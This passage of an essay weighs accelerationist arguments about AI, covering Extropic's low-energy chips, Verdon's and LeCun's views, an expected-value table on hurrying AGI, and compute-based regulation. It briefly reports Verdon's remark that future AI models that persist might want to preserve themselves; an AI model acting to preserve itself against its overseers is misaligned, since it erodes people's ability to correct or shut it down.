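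In September, Extropic turned to transformers, the models that most customers use. *Z1T* (2026) presents a transformer-like network for Z1 that is estimated to use less than a hundredth of the energy GPUs need. A transformer needs definite numbers, so the chip has to average many random samples, which reduces its energy advantage. For a pbit that is on half the time, measuring that fraction to within about one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent samples. A conventional chip handles the steps that Z1 can't do. Extropic calls this an initial study, and reports that the loss of its sparse models falls with scale much as it does for ordinary transformers.

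Verdon said on the podcast that it was "hard to beat getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt". That exaggerates the result, since the figure is an estimate for black-and-white pictures of clothes. Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Quanta Magazine that thermodynamic computers are so far only as capable as the small neural networks of around 1990.

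The US government is nevertheless interested. Extropic (2026) announced in July that it had signed a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $75 million. The letter isn't binding, and the money depends on further negotiation and on the company meeting its targets. Government funding is awkward for someone who thinks markets find new technologies better than governments do, though a grant involves much less government intervention than state control.

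Energy could limit how widely people use AI. One leading AI chip for every person on Earth, at about a kilowatt each with cooling, would take 8.3 terawatts, more than twice the world's electricity generation. In practice many people share a chip, so this limit is distant. Verdon's solution is also compatible with the scaling hypothesis. If Z1 can run transformer-like models on a hundredth of the energy, companies could scale current methods further. Unlike LeCun, who doubts that current models learn the right things, Verdon has doubts mainly about the hardware.

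### What Verdon thinks of AGI

Verdon told Hsu that people who call the arrival of AGI a "singularity" are misled by their choice of coordinates. In the coordinates a distant observer usually uses, something impossible seems to happen at the edge of a black hole, but a person falling in would cross it without noticing anything special. Verdon thinks human-level AI looks like a similar boundary because people measure intelligence against themselves. He said that reaching human level would be just the beginning.

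He thinks AI has yet to master the everyday physics that a robot needs. He expects it to move on to biology next, and then to the behaviour of matter at the quantum scale. He also wants it to develop in directions that don't resemble human thought. By this standard, it is not very important whether language models reach AGI, and an accelerationist can accept LeCun's criticisms without giving up anything essential.

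But Verdon's confidence that speed is safe does depend on technical claims. He thinks people who expected a machine to improve itself overnight had ignored the physical limits on computing. He also described current models as "stateless machines" that start up, read some notes, do a little work and shut down, with little or no interest in surviving. He conceded that if this changed, they might want to preserve themselves. Yet he also hopes everyone will own a personal AI that keeps learning as they use it, which would remove one of the features he finds reassuring.

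### How the technical answer changes the stakes

If current methods are enough, the benefits and dangers of AGI will both come sooner. Take the earlier example, in which AGI prevents a tenth of all deaths, so that getting it a year sooner saves 6 million lives. If p is the chance that current methods produce it, the expected gain from hurrying by a year is

p × (6 million − added risk of extinction × 8.3 billion)

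| | Hurrying adds 0.05% risk | Hurrying adds 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 0.2 million lives saved | 0.2 million lives lost |
| p = 80% | 1.5 million lives saved | 1.8 million lives lost |

Raising p, the probability that scaling works, from 10% to 80% makes the expected gain or loss eight times as large, but only the judgement about risk determines which it is. Someone who becomes convinced that scaling will work therefore has reason to care more about AI policy, but not yet to favour speed or caution.

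This calculation leaves out AI that falls short of AGI, which would still be useful to both doctors and criminals. Its benefits and dangers may not shrink equally. A weaker AI is much less likely to cause a disaster that nobody survives, and people can learn from smaller disasters. The case for trial and error is therefore strongest if current methods fall short of AGI, but that is also when hurrying would gain the least. If those methods do reach AGI, delay would lead to many more deaths, but mistakes would also be more likely to be irreversible.

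### If language models are a dead end

LeCun told the Financial Times in the same interview that debate about existential risk was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a machine that could learn as well as a cat. Many people draw a similar conclusion from the faults of language models, but it follows only if no other kind of dangerous AI will come soon. LeCun thinks other methods could produce human-level AI within about ten years, and his own company is working on one.

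He takes reassurance instead from his belief that its designers will be able to build in goals and limits that keep it under control. That may prove true, but the faults of language models are no evidence for it. A new method could even bring more abrupt change than scaling, because companies could use the enormous data centres they had already built for language models to enlarge the new system within months.

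LeCun also said that regulating advanced AI now was like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. This is a good argument against detailed design rules, since officials in 1925 could not have known what a jet engine needed. It doesn't rule out deciding in advance what would justify stronger measures. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. They compare this to military planning, in which governments prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Dangers that don't require AGI, such as help with hacking, call for a response whether or not language models can scale to general intelligence.

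### If scaling works

Some accelerationists draw the opposite conclusion, that AI is improving so predictably that regulation is futile. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress," Verdon told Hsu. He thinks that if the United States and China agreed to pause, both would secretly continue because the rewards are too great. He said that to enforce a ban, a government would have to control every bit of computing power and every person in a basement trying to build a computer.

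This reasoning assumes that nobody can control access to the resources AI developers need, and scaling makes that assumption less plausible. If progress takes 100,000 specialised chips and a power station's worth of electricity, a government can find the building and count the chips. Regulation would be much harder if anyone with a good idea and a laptop could build AGI.

More efficient methods could make Verdon's assumption true, and they already weaken rules based on compute. A 2025 California law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Extropic's chips could make enforcement harder still. If they cut power use a hundredfold, work that now needs a 100-megawatt data centre would need one megawatt. A 10,000-fold cut would reduce that to ten kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens use.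 The company also says it can make its chips on older production lines, so controlling the most advanced factories would no longer be enough to enforce the rules.

Even Verdon doesn't think all regulation is futile. He suggested on the podcast that a central authority might have a single control, like a central bank's interest rate, because too little information reaches the top for it to manage the details. But he wants no rules "until we figure out" how the technology works. Yudkowsky also starts from the fact that nobody understands the technology, but he concludes that it shouldn't be built.
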